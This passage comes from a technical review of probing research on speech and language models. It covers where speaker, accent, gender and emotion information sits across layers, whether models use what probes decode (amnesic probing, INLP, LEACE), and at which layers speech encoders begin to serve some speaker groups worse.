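The word "semantic" here covers rhythm (e.g. pauses in unusual places), pronunciation (e.g. different sounds for the same spelling) and vocabulary (e.g. different words altogether). Only vocabulary has much to do with meaning. The hypothesis is easier to test if the three are separated.

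The best test for pronunciation keeps the word constant. In *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared recordings of a single word, such as *water*, by two Scottish speakers and one southern English speaker. A representation passes if the two Scottish recordings are closer to each other than a Scottish recording is to the English one. Accent was most prominent in the fairly early layers of HuBERT, and training for speech recognition reduced it substantially. Pronunciation thus seems to fade as gender does, contrary to what persistent dialect information would suggest. However, Zhong's team first reduced the hidden states to a limited set of discrete codes, and they measured distances, which can miss a property that a probe would find.

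*What Can an Accent Identifier Learn?* (Yang, Shekar and colleagues, 2023) gives some support to the idea that information about pronunciation persists. Fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 to identify accents enriched the information about phonemes and prosody in the top two layers, and training for speech recognition had partly similar effects. If both tasks draw on the same details of pronunciation, training a model to recognise speech could help preserve them.

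The evidence on rhythm and melody is also mixed. *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models* (2024) found that training for speech recognition made tone and stress easier to detect in later layers, even where spelling doesn't mark them. The effect was less robust for accents that belong to a phrase rather than a word. Misplaced pauses also involve phrases, so the finding only weakly supports Herron's example of non-native speakers.

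These experiments do not test the role of vocabulary. A simple baseline would be a probe that receives only the transcripts. If it identified speakers' dialects as accurately as a probe on the last layer, word choice alone could explain why dialect information persists to that layer.

The evidence that gender information fades is stronger, at least for encoders that output letters directly. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) found that fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT reduced gender information in the last layers and concentrated what remained in the first and last frames of a recording. Averaging over all frames dilutes this remaining information, so the decline may look steeper than it is.

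Whisper, which also learns from transcripts, behaves differently. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that gender was most readable at layer 25 of Whisper-large-v3's encoder, with 94.6% accuracy, and accent at layer 22. *Layer-Wise Probing of Paralinguistic Attributes in Fine-Tuned Whisper for Kazakh Speech* (Aldabergen, Kynabay and Kadyrov, 2026) found gender almost perfectly readable at every layer of a smaller Whisper, and no significant change in how readable age was. The data include only 31 speakers, so a test set of one fifth would have just six. Still, recognition training evidently doesn't always remove gender. Whisper's decoder writes the text, so training may push the top of the encoder less strongly towards representing only letters.

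### Training a layer to keep or lose the speaker

Engineers can also control speaker information directly. Domain-enhancing training adds a classifier to a chosen layer so that the recogniser learns to make speakers easy to distinguish there. Domain-adversarial training adds a similar classifier but reverses its gradient, so that the recogniser learns to make speakers hard to distinguish. Herron's probes use the same kind of reversal, but here it changes the speech model itself.

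Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing and Adversarial*, studied how to combine the two. Written as one objective, the combination is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASR}}+(1-p_1)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spk}}(h^{\ell_1})+\mathcal{L}_{\text{spk}}(R(h^{\ell_2})).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASR}}$ is the recognition loss and each $\mathcal{L}_{\text{spk}}$ is the loss of a speaker classifier, one at a lower layer $\ell_1$ and one at a higher layer $\ell_2$. The lower and upper classifiers assign probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ to the correct speaker. When $p_1$ is 0.9, the lower classifier's loss gets a weight of only 0.1. The function *R* leaves the hidden state unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by $-p_2$, so the reversed gradient weakens as the voice becomes harder to recognise.

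Their recogniser had 12 blocks and was trained on telephone conversations. Enhancement worked best at block 5, where it lowered the word error rate from 12.4% to 12.0%, and the adversary worked best at block 9, where it lowered the rate to 12.1%. Using both at once gave no further gain, perhaps because they pull the same hidden states in opposite directions. Enhancing first and applying the adversary afterwards lowered the error rate to 11.6%. On clean audiobook recordings, the improvement was only 0.1 points. The adversary hardly changed speaker accuracy in blocks more than one below the block where it was applied.

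Herron and colleagues placed the enhancing classifier at layer 10 of their large models and the adversarial one at layer 21. Compared with ordinary recognition training, the enhancing classifier made gender and age easier to detect, and the adversarial one made them harder to detect in the later layers. Neither had much effect on how easily dialect, ethnicity or native-speaker status could be detected. These three categories also have the largest differences in error rate.

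In principle, a perfect adversary would remove dialect as well. Each speaker has one recorded dialect, so the dialect *G* follows from the speaker's identity *S*, and a hidden state can't contain more information about *G* than about *S*:

$$I(G;h)\leq I(S;h).$$

If dialect can still be decoded from layer 21, the layer still contains information about the speaker, even though the classifier used in adversarial training can no longer detect it.

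The directions of the hidden states support this reading. At layer 10, the main directions that separate speakers were similar to those that separate groups. At layer 21, gender and native-speaker status lay much further from the main speaker directions, which suggests that training had partly moved this information to where the classifier could not detect it. Herron and colleagues had anticipated this problem and chose a more powerful classifier after finding that a linear one erased less group information.

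### Do voices and sounds use separate directions?

An adversary can suppress speaker information without ruining the transcript only if speaker and phonetic information are separable. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) tested this in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, using recurrent models that predict upcoming frames. They averaged all frames for each of 40 speakers and, separately, for each of 39 phones. They then applied principal component analysis to each set of averages to find the directions in which the speakers differ most and those in which the phones differ most.

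For the top 20 speaker directions in the largest model, the cosine similarity with the closest phone direction averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26. This is weak evidence that speaker and phone information are separate, because random directions in the same 512-dimensional space would score about 0.1. Liu and colleagues found stronger evidence by subtracting the speaker directions from the hidden states, the same method Acevedo and colleagues used to remove grammar from text models. The error rate for identifying speakers rose from 0.45% to 82.30%, while the error rate for phones barely changed, from 25.18% to 25.37%. Removing directions learned from 251 other people also worked on the 40 test speakers, though less completely, with a speaker error rate of 65.5%.

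Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, extended the analysis to transformers, including HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. They removed the speaker directions one by one and measured how much the phone averages still differed. Speaker and phone directions were largely separate in all trained models, but the leading ones were strongly aligned in an untrained recurrent network, so training must produce some of the separation. Within each model, phones also tended to be easier to identify from layers with better separation.

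Gubian and colleagues found the same in all their pretraining languages, and also found that tone was largely separate from both phone and speaker information. Tone and speaker overlapped somewhat more than phone and speaker did, as expected, since both depend on pitch.

These experiments say less about accents, because averaging removes much of what an accent is. The average hidden state for speaker *s* and phone *p* can be written as

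$$h_{s,p}=m+a_s+b_p+c_{s,p},$$

where *m* is the overall average, $a_s$ shifts all of a speaker's sounds alike, $b_p$ belongs to the phone, and $c_{s,p}$ is whatever is special about this speaker's version of this phone. A deep voice belongs mostly in $a_s$, and a Scottish *r* mostly in $c_{s,p}$. Averaging over phones or speakers cancels $c_{s,p}$, so the experiments show only that $a_s$ and $b_p$ use separate directions.

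This suggests another explanation for Herron's results. A recogniser can discard a shift that affects all sounds alike and still identify each phone, but it is harder to discard how a speaker pronounces *r* and still recognise the sound as an *r*. Information about gender and age would then fade more easily than information about dialect, even if dialect isn't semantic. Dialect could be detectable even from averaged frames because every speaker in the recordings says the same few sounds in the wake phrase, so the differences in pronunciation don't cancel out.

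Gender is easy to read because it follows the direction in which the model's features vary most. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, averaged the layer 6 features of WavLM-large over each recording and looked for the directions with the greatest variance. The first followed pitch and gender, the second loudness and speaking rate, and the fourth a resonance of the vocal tract. Any method that favours high-variance directions will therefore find gender before almost anything else about the speaker.

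### Emotion

Emotion changes from one recording to the next, so a model can't infer it from the speaker's identity alone. Aldabergen and colleagues probed for emotion in their fine-tuned Whisper encoder, using 1,381 Kazakh recordings with six emotion labels. The accuracy of both linear and MLP probes rose until layers 4 to 6 of 12 and then declined. Speaker identity was clearest slightly earlier, around layers 2 to 5.

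The emotion peak is statistically significant but small. The researchers measured how consistently the layers ranked in the same order across test items and got about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also balanced the training and test sets by emotion but not by speaker, so the probe may have learned how particular people sound when angry.

In Chiu's 12-block models, probe accuracy for emotion peaked later, at layers 7 to 11, but the curves were fairly flat. Accuracy reached about 92% to 93% on validation data, but always answering "neutral" would score about 84%, because that share of the corpus comes from sources in which every recording counts as neutral. The emotional recordings come from five other collections, so a probe could also do well by detecting differences between studios rather than emotion.

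### From the encoder into a language model

When a speech encoder feeds a language model, information about the speaker can carry over into the language model's layers. In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) traced this information through the layers of three models, using prompts that end in phrases such as "The speaker's gender is". At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the last word and checked whether the correct answer was more probable than the other options. The share of correct answers is the layer's information score, $I^\ell$.

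To summarise the curve, they compute a "critical layer". With |*Y*| possible answers, each layer gets the weight

$$s^\ell=\max\!\left(0,\; I^\ell-\frac{1.2}{|Y|}\right),\qquad \ell^*=\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, s^\ell}{\sum_\ell s^\ell}.$$

A layer counts only if its accuracy is clearly above chance, which for two genders means more than 60%. The critical layer is an average, like Tenney's centre of gravity, not the point where the answer first appears. The table gives the values for the three models, with the final accuracy in brackets. Each model's language model has 32 blocks.

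| Model | Gender | Spoken language | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 23.9 (85%) | 26.2 (92%) | 28.8 (34%) |
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 25.6 (67%) | 28.0 (89%) | 30.9 (43%) |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | 24.4 (86%) | 28.6 (90%) | 29.9 (64%) |

Gender can be read from the lowest layers of a speech encoder, but here it appears only deep in the language model. The lens detects gender information only when that information favours the word "male" or "female", so it misses gender encoded in any other form. In the two Qwen models, the gender score peaked in the middle-to-late layers and then fell, unlike the scores for the other properties.

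Yang and colleagues report that the score generally rises with depth for recordings the model gets right, but peaks partway and then drops sharply for those it gets wrong. They conclude that later layers degrade information from earlier ones. Part of the drop is automatic, because a recording counts as wrong when the correct answer loses at the last layer, so this group's final score is zero by definition. With two options, even random guesses at the earlier layers would score near 50% before the fall to zero. The drop therefore shows that information about the correct answer was lost only if the peak is well above chance.

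They tested the idea by scaling up the hidden state from the most informative layer and adding it to the state five layers later. This raised DeSTA2's accuracy by 16.3% in relative terms, more than adding a randomly chosen layer did. The gain is only about three percentage points, because the test used animal sounds, DeSTA2's weakest category, where its average accuracy was 19%, against 11% for guessing. A similar gain has not yet been shown for information about speakers.

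Another experiment prevented the last word of the prompt from drawing on the audio, but let all earlier words do so. Accuracy fell in most cases. The word "gender" therefore did not contain enough information about the voice for the model to answer from the text positions alone, and the model was still using the audio when it produced its answer.

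## Does a model use what a probe can read?

Most of the layer curves so far show where a property is readable. Researchers often want to conclude more, for example that a recogniser uses a speaker's dialect at layer 10 because a probe detects it there. Reviews of the field have warned against this step for years, from Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The conclusion follows only if three things are true:

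1. The probe detects the property itself and not something correlated with it.
2. Later blocks depend on this information.
3. They depend on it at the layer, and in the form, in which the probe found it.

Correlated features can be hard to notice. *When Models Know More Than They Say* tested whether Llama 3 models recognise lines with parallel structure in Augustine's sermons. Probes that ranked candidate lines reached a mean average precision of 0.93, but the models scored only 0.17 to 0.18 when asked directly. The probes may have detected closeness rather than parallel structure. Parallel lines usually stand close together, and ranking the candidates by their distance in the text scored 0.98. The prompts lacked this cue because the researchers had shuffled the candidates, so the gap in scores may not reflect knowledge that the models have but don't use.

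Models also keep information that their task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on tasks that either required a property, such as tense or the grammatical number of the subject, or could be solved without it. Probes read the property about equally well in both cases, even when the models had learned their word vectors from scratch.

A model may also use the information in a form that the probe does not capture. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-block transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the last one still open. Probes recovered how deeply each position was nested and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting tree. Yet removing the directions for depth, or the main ones for distance, from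 the hidden states barely affected accuracy. Blocking the attention link to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random link.

When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys, however, they found that depth and distance do help steer this model's attention to the right bracket. Removing the two properties from the hidden states alone would have suggested that the model does not use them.

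### Readable, prominent and used

A linear probe can read a property that accounts for little of a layer's variance. In the earlier example, where the voice has a large coordinate (±10) and grammatical number a small one (±1), a linear probe reads both perfectly, although the voice accounts for 100/101 of the variance. If the recogniser uses only number, the voice is unused even though it is readable and more prominent. A probe can show that a property is readable, and the property's share of the variance measures how prominent it is, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it.

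To measure prominence, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, turn the probe around. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the hidden states from a set *F* of known features. Its error is the unexplained variance,

$$\text{UV}(F)=\frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2}=1-R^2,$$

where $h_i$ is a hidden state, $\hat h_i$ the prediction for it and $\bar h$ the average of all hidden states. The researchers then leave out one kind of feature *j* and fit the regression again. The increase, $\text{UV}(F\setminus j)-\text{UV}(F)$, is what *j* contributes beyond the other features. In the example, leaving out the voice raises the unexplained variance from 0 to 0.99, and leaving out number raises it from 0 to 0.01.

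Shen and colleagues applied this to single frames of audiobook recordings. In the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at layer 12 and the phone with 70.3% at layer 9. Both scores are averaged over labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The scores are not comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels. In the encoding probe, speaker identity contributed less than phones and less than acoustic measurements such as pitch.

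The number of features cannot account for the result. A larger set tends to explain more variance, but the speaker label has about 250 coordinates and the acoustic measurements only 25. The use of single frames might account for it, because the sounds change from frame to frame while the speaker stays the same, so speaker identity cannot explain any of the variation within a recording. Speaker identity would probably explain more of the variation in averages over whole recordings, like the WavLM averages whose main direction followed pitch and gender.

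Fine-tuning for speech recognition made speaker identity less prominent and made phones more prominent in the upper layers. Fine-tuning for speaker identification made speaker identity more prominent than phones. In that model, from about layer 7 on, leaving out the phones or the acoustic measurements barely changed how much variance was explained, while leaving out the speaker left nearly all of it unexplained. Probes could still read phones from these layers with some success, even though phones were no longer prominent there.

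The reversal may apply only to familiar voices. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned this model on the same collection of recordings they used for the analysis, so it had learned to tell these speakers apart. Another wav2vec 2.0 model, trained to identify speakers on a different collection, gave results much like those of the version without fine-tuning.

The encoding probe can also separate grammar from vocabulary. *Wave to Syntax* had concluded that most of the syntactic information in speech models is tied to particular words. Shen and colleagues described each word by its context-free fastText vector and a set of syntactic features. In BERT and two versions of wav2vec 2.0, leaving out the word vectors raised the unexplained variance more, but leaving out the syntactic features raised it too. Vocabulary therefore doesn't account for everything the syntactic features explain.

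It is less clear how much of the remainder is grammar. The syntactic features include the word's position and the number of words in the recording, which a model could represent without any grammar. Vocabulary's lead over syntax also depends partly on the size of the word vectors. Compressing them from 100 coordinates to 25 reduced their contribution to about 57% of its original value.

### Do models with more readable syntax have better grammar?

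The prominence of information in a model still doesn't show whether the model uses it. One indirect test is to compare models. If they use the syntax that probes find, those with higher probe scores might also make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues looked for this relation in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammatical ability on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 English minimal pairs. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

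They used three probes: the structural probe, a variant that only rotates and rescales the hidden states, and one that predicts which word each word depends on. For each probe, they fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0+\beta_1\,(\text{syntax score})+\beta_2\,(\text{control score})+\varepsilon,$$

with and without the control term. The control score comes from the syntax-free control probe described earlier, which accounts for models whose hidden states are simply better all round. The researchers trained it only on pairs of words with the same part of speech.

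Without the control, the slopes were 0.133, 0.127 and 0.000, and none was statistically significant (p = 0.12, 0.16 and 1.00). Adding the control lowered the first slope to 0.109. Results for single sentences were hardly better. On four of the hardest test sets, the researchers checked whether the structural probe found the link that decides the pair, such as the one between subject and verb. On three of these sets, for most models, finding this link and judging the pair correctly coincided in only about 40% to 60% of cases.

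The exception was anaphor agreement, as in *the girls admired themselves* versus *the girls admired herself*. The structural probe and its variant predicted accuracy there, even after correction for the number of tests. Agarwal and colleagues suspect a coincidence, because the control probe also predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, for no obvious reason. Their suspicion is reasonable given how many correlations were tested, but the slopes for anaphors barely changed when the control score was added, so a real relation remains possible.

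The study is good evidence against choosing between models by their probe scores, but much weaker evidence against the view that each model uses the syntax a probe can read from it. One model's hidden states might reproduce 70% of the links in a syntax tree and another's 80%, with both including the link between subject and verb. Both models could then use that link and choose the right verb endings equally often. The estimate is also imprecise, since a slope of 0.133 with that p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.30. Ten more points on the probe could therefore still go with three more points on BLiMP. A strong correlation would not have proved that the models use this syntax either, since better training could improve both scores independently.

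### Removing a property

A more direct test changes the hidden states of a single model. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property and see whether the model's predictions suffer. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear probe with weights *W*. It then deletes everything this probe can read,

$$h \leftarrow h - W^{+}W h,$$

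where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of *W*. A new probe may still find the property along other directions, so the method repeats both steps until a probe does no better than always giving the most common label.

Deleting directions from the hidden states could harm the model whatever information they carry, so Elazar and colleagues also test the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. As a second control, they add the correct labels back to the damaged hidden states and retrain the output step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the loss.

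The table shows the results for the last layer of BERT-base, which has 768 coordinates. The input included the words BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
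| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe read phrase boundaries more easily than dependency labels, but removing phrase boundaries slightly improved BERT's predictions. BERT apparently does not use them at this layer, perhaps because it has already used them in lower layers. Removing parts of speech harmed the predictions far more than removing random directions did. The comparison is less useful for dependency labels, because both removals deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions and left little of the hidden state.

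Masking the words to be predicted lowered BERT's starting accuracy to 57% and showed how the model uses parts of speech. Removing information about broad part-of-speech categories cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In one sentence, BERT replaced *and* with *rotate*. There are thousands of nouns and few conjunctions, so knowing that a masked word is a noun helps less than knowing that it is a conjunction.

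Elazar and colleagues then removed properties from one layer at a time and ran the remaining layers. With the words visible, removing broad parts of speech did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, where performance fell 41 points more than when random directions were removed. This differs from the BERT pipeline, which placed parts of speech early. Names also mattered most at layer 11, which fits the pipeline better. With the words masked, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, and names mattered most at layer 4.

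The rankings differ partly because later blocks can restore information that was removed. With the words visible, later probes recovered parts of speech with a loss of 6 to 13 points after a removal in one of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points after a removal higher up. Removing a property early may therefore do little harm even if the next block uses it, because the model can rebuild it from the context or from traces that a linear method leaves behind. Removal thus identifies the layers where the loss of a property is hardest to recover from, which can differ from the layers where a probe reads it most easily.

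### Collateral damage

The number of directions that INLP deletes makes its results hard to trust. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a more careful method, which builds on a theorem about linear probes. Such a probe cannot reduce its average penalty below that of a constant guess if, and only if, the average hidden state is the same for every label. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal, and LEACE does so with the smallest possible change:

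$$h \leftarrow h - M^{+}P\,M\,(h-\bar h).$$

Here *M* rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* picks out the directions that correlate with the label, and $M^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 directions from BERT, while INLP removed 360.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of Elazar's experiment with both methods. The table again gives word prediction accuracy, which started at 94.1%.

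| Property | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | LEACE | Random, as many as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the targeted ones in two of three cases, so the experiment could not show that BERT uses those properties. With LEACE, targeted removal always did more harm than random removal. This is stronger evidence that BERT uses the properties, but the effect is much smaller. Removing dependency labels lowered performance by 7 points with LEACE and by 85 with INLP.

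Collateral damage can also shift the layer that appears most important. In the BERT experiment in *LEACE*, removing part-of-speech information with INLP did the most harm at layer 6, while removing it with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found a peak at layer 11 after subtracting the effect of random directions, so layer 11 is probably the better answer for visible words.

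Because LEACE does little other damage, researchers can apply it at every layer, which gives later blocks less chance to recover the removed information. When *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information this way from LLaMA 7B, a text decoder, the model's average prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random removal had no effect. A cruder method raised it to 3.24 bits, which is worse than predicting words from their frequency alone (2.90). Both results show that the model depends on parts of speech, but the cruder method would greatly overstate how much.

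*On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* used the same layer-by-layer procedure to remove gender from two speech recognisers. On LibriSpeech, wav2vec 2.0's word error rate went from 2.76% to 2.77%, so it can evidently transcribe read speech without linearly readable gender information. HuBERT's rose from 2.07% to 2.90%, which is 40% more errors, although the paper describes the effects as mostly slight. Without a random control, it is unclear whether the loss of gender information caused the extra errors.

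Even for wav2vec 2.0, the result is more informative about the top layers than the bottom ones. After gender was removed in the early layers, each block made it almost fully readable again, and a non-linear probe could find it even before the block ran. Only the last two layers did not recover it.

No linear erasure method can rule out that a model uses the information left behind. In the toy model from the beginning, grammatical number first appears in the ±1 form, which averages 0 for both singular and plural nouns. LEACE would therefore leave it unchanged, and the next block could still use it.

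### Encoded but not expressed

A model may make some mistakes because it fails to use information it holds, rather than because it lacks that information. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) studied this with sentences such as *John told Mary to leave*, where Mary is to leave, and *John promised Mary to leave*, where John is. A model that always picks the name nearest to *leave* gets the first right and the second wrong.

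They compared three measurements on 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German: the model's own answer to a question such as who is understood to leave, the logit lens applied to the hidden states at each layer, and a linear probe. For the lens and the probe, they reported the best layer. In each of seven models, the probe scored at least as high as the lens, and the lens at least as high as the model's answers. The gap was largest for the small Qwen3-0.6B Instruct on *promise* sentences, where the model answered 25% correctly, the lens scored 67% and the probe 90%.

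Part of this order comes from the method, because with only 48 sentences, the best of many layers will beat a single score by luck. A probe could also succeed by recognising the verb, since the answer for *promise* is always the subject. To check this, Lu and colleagues tested probes on verbs missing from the training data. For *promise* sentences, only the probes on the largest model, Qwen3-14B Instruct, kept their accuracy (96% on familiar verbs and 94% on new ones, at the layer they tested). In the six smaller models, including the one with the largest gap, the probes had mostly learned to recognise the verbs.

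The 14-billion-parameter model should therefore provide the best evidence for unexpressed knowledge, but how well it answers seems to depend heavily on how the researchers asked. Its probe reached 100% on *promise* sentences, while the model chose the right paraphrase only 58% of the time. When the researchers presented the two options in both orders and averaged the results, the model got 94% to 96% of these sentences right. Another scoring method gave 50%. Most of the gap may come from how the model handles the question format, rather than from a general failure to use what it has encoded about the sentence.

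Lu and colleagues also pushed the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B Instruct along the direction that the probe had learned. They tried ten strengths, and none of the answers they were tracking changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found something similar with a sparse autoencoder, which splits hidden states into many separate features. Many of the features that a probe weighted most heavily had little influence on the model's answers, so a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses.

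Copying whole hidden states from one sentence into another did have an effect. Lu and colleagues measured how much more often a wrong answer became right when the copied states came from a sentence the model had answered correctly than when they came from one it had got wrong. In two base models, this difference was greatest at or near the layer where the probe did best. In two models trained to follow instructions, it was greatest ten layers after the probe's best layer, at layer 26 instead of 16 in the small Qwen3 and layer 27 instead of 17 in the large one.

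The researchers started copying only at the probe's best layer, so they could not have found an effect that peaks earlier. Exactly where the effect peaks in the base models is therefore uncertain. In the two instruction-trained models, though, changing the hidden states clearly did most to correct the answers at a different layer from the one where the probe worked best.

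## At which layer do speech models start to serve some speakers worse?

Probes for age or dialect test whether a layer contains information about a speaker's group. To test whether the layer also works worse for that group, a probe has to perform the model's task. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) did this for eight encoders in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* At every layer, they trained one linear probe to transcribe speech and another to identify the speaker, then compared error rates across groups. They found gaps from the first transformer layer on. The best layers for speaker identification had the smallest gaps, but the best layers for transcription had nearly the largest.

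### Two tasks at every layer

Seven of the eight encoders are self-supervised speech models: two sizes of WavLM, four versions of wav2vec 2.0, and BEST-RQ, which also learns by masked prediction. One version of wav2vec 2.0 was trained on 53 languages and another only on French. The eighth is the encoder from Whisper-medium.

The recordings are the voice commands in the two corpora described earlier. Sonos comes from *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset* (Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues, 2024) and Fair-Speech from *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The Sonos speakers recorded their commands in clean conditions, close to the microphone.

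For speaker identification, the researchers drew 15 recordings of each speaker in the Sonos dataset, trained the probe on 80% of them and tested it on the rest, so the voices in the test also appeared in training. For recognition, the test speakers were new. Fair-Speech has no speaker identifiers, so the researchers clustered recordings with similar hidden states and treated each cluster as one person. They ran every experiment five times.

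They measure a group's relative error as its distance from the average, and summarise a category such as age by the mean absolute gap:

$$\text{Err}_{\text{rel}}(g)=\text{Err}(g)-\text{Err}(\text{all}),\qquad \text{gap}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\big|\text{Err}_{\text{rel}}(g)\big| .$$

Here *G* is the set of groups in the category, Err(*g*) is the error rate for group *g*, and Err(all) is the error rate for all test recordings. The researchers prefer this measure to the difference between the best and worst groups because it also takes into account the groups in between. With only two groups, Err(all) lies between their error rates, so the mean absolute gap is always half the difference between them. The measure has no sign, so a gap of 5 points can favour either group.

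### Opposite patterns

The two tasks do not disadvantage the same people. These are the results for Sonos:

| Speakers | Recognition | Speaker identification |
|---|---|---|
| Non-native speakers | Worse, increasingly so in deeper layers | Nearly equal |
| Children aged 9–16 | Worst of all age bands | Worst of all age bands |
| Women | Hardly any difference from men | Worse than men at most layers |
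| Adults over 41 | Best | Best |

In speaker identification, the error rate and the gaps between speaker groups were smallest in the earliest layers. As the error rate rose in deeper layers, the gaps widened to the disadvantage of children and women. Error rate and gap size had a statistically significant positive correlation for both age and gender in all the self-supervised models.

In recognition, the correlation was negative. As the error rate fell, gaps by age and native-speaker status grew in every self-supervised model, and gaps by dialect grew in all but the French one. In Whisper and BEST-RQ, the gaps kept growing up to the layer with the fewest errors. In the other models, they levelled off and shrank slightly just before that layer. The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because neighbouring layers share most of their running sum and are not independent observations.

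The number of speakers also limits what the results can show. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point difference takes about 35 speakers per group if individual error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. A 5-point difference would take four times as many, about 140. The Sonos test set has 88 non-native speakers, and running the recognition experiment five times retrains the probe but adds no speakers.

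Fair-Speech gave similar correlations for ethnicity in all the models, and for age and native-speaker status in most. However, the groups in this corpus differ in more than one respect. The benchmarking paper found that men had about twice the error rate of women, and that several groups of non-native speakers did better than average. In comparisons between people who differed in only one attribute, the gaps for age and gender disappeared, but Black speakers still had higher error rates. The layer-wise gaps for age in Fair-Speech may therefore partly be gaps between ethnic groups. Native-speaker status may even have opposite effects in the two corpora, which an unsigned measure would not show.

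### Could one constant disadvantage produce both patterns?

An average error rate near 0% or 100% leaves little room for a gap. If two equally large groups have error rates of 90% and 88%, the mean absolute gap is 1 point. If they have rates of 30% and 20%, it is 5 points. The second layer is better for both groups and has a gap five times as large. Whether it is also less fair depends on the measure, as these invented error rates illustrate:

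| Error rates of two equal groups | Mean absolute gap | Gap divided by average error | Ratio of the odds of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 88% | 1 point | 1% | 1.2 |
| 30% and 20% | 5 points | 20% | 1.7 |
| 2% and 1% | 0.5 points | 33% | 2.0 |
| 40% and 30% | 5 points | 14% | 1.6 |

The odds of an error are the error rate divided by the rate of correct answers, so an error rate of 20% gives odds of 1 to 4. Sekkat and colleagues use such ratios to compare how often a voice assistant understands different groups. The first two rows could come from an early and a late layer in speech recognition, where all three measures grow. The last two could come from an early and a late layer in speaker identification, where the absolute gap grows tenfold while the other two measures fall.

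In the layer-wise study, Herron and colleagues used absolute differences because they wanted to correlate the gap with the error rate. Many studies, including the benchmarking paper with the same first author, instead divide the gap by the average error. The result depends on the error rate, so correlating the two would invalidate the statistical test. For example, a constant gap of 5 points grows from 5% to 20% of the average error as that error falls from 100% to 25%. Dividing would thus have produced the recognition pattern even if the gap had stayed the same.

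But absolute gaps also depend on the average error when it is close to a limit. Similar probes on Sonos identified speakers almost perfectly in Herron and colleagues' study of speaker groups. If a layer gets 2% of the recordings wrong, the error rate for children, who make up 328 of the 1,038 speakers, could not exceed 6.3% even if every error concerned a child. In speech recognition, the average error can instead be close to its upper limit. The researchers describe the earliest layers as entirely ineffective at recognition, and if the average word error rate is 98%, no group can be more than 2 points worse without exceeding 100%. Inserted words can push the rate above 100%, and some Fair-Speech speakers average more than that, but a weak linear probe probably omits words more often than it adds them.

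How much the gap should shrink near these limits can be estimated by assuming that one group's odds of an error are always θ times the other's. If the better-served group has error rate *p*, the difference between the two is

$$\frac{(\theta-1)\,p\,(1-p)}{1+(\theta-1)\,p},$$

which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and largest in between. With θ = 2, the values are:

| Better-served group | Worse-served group | Mean absolute gap |
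|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 18.2% | 4.1 points |
| 40% | 57.1% | 8.6 points |
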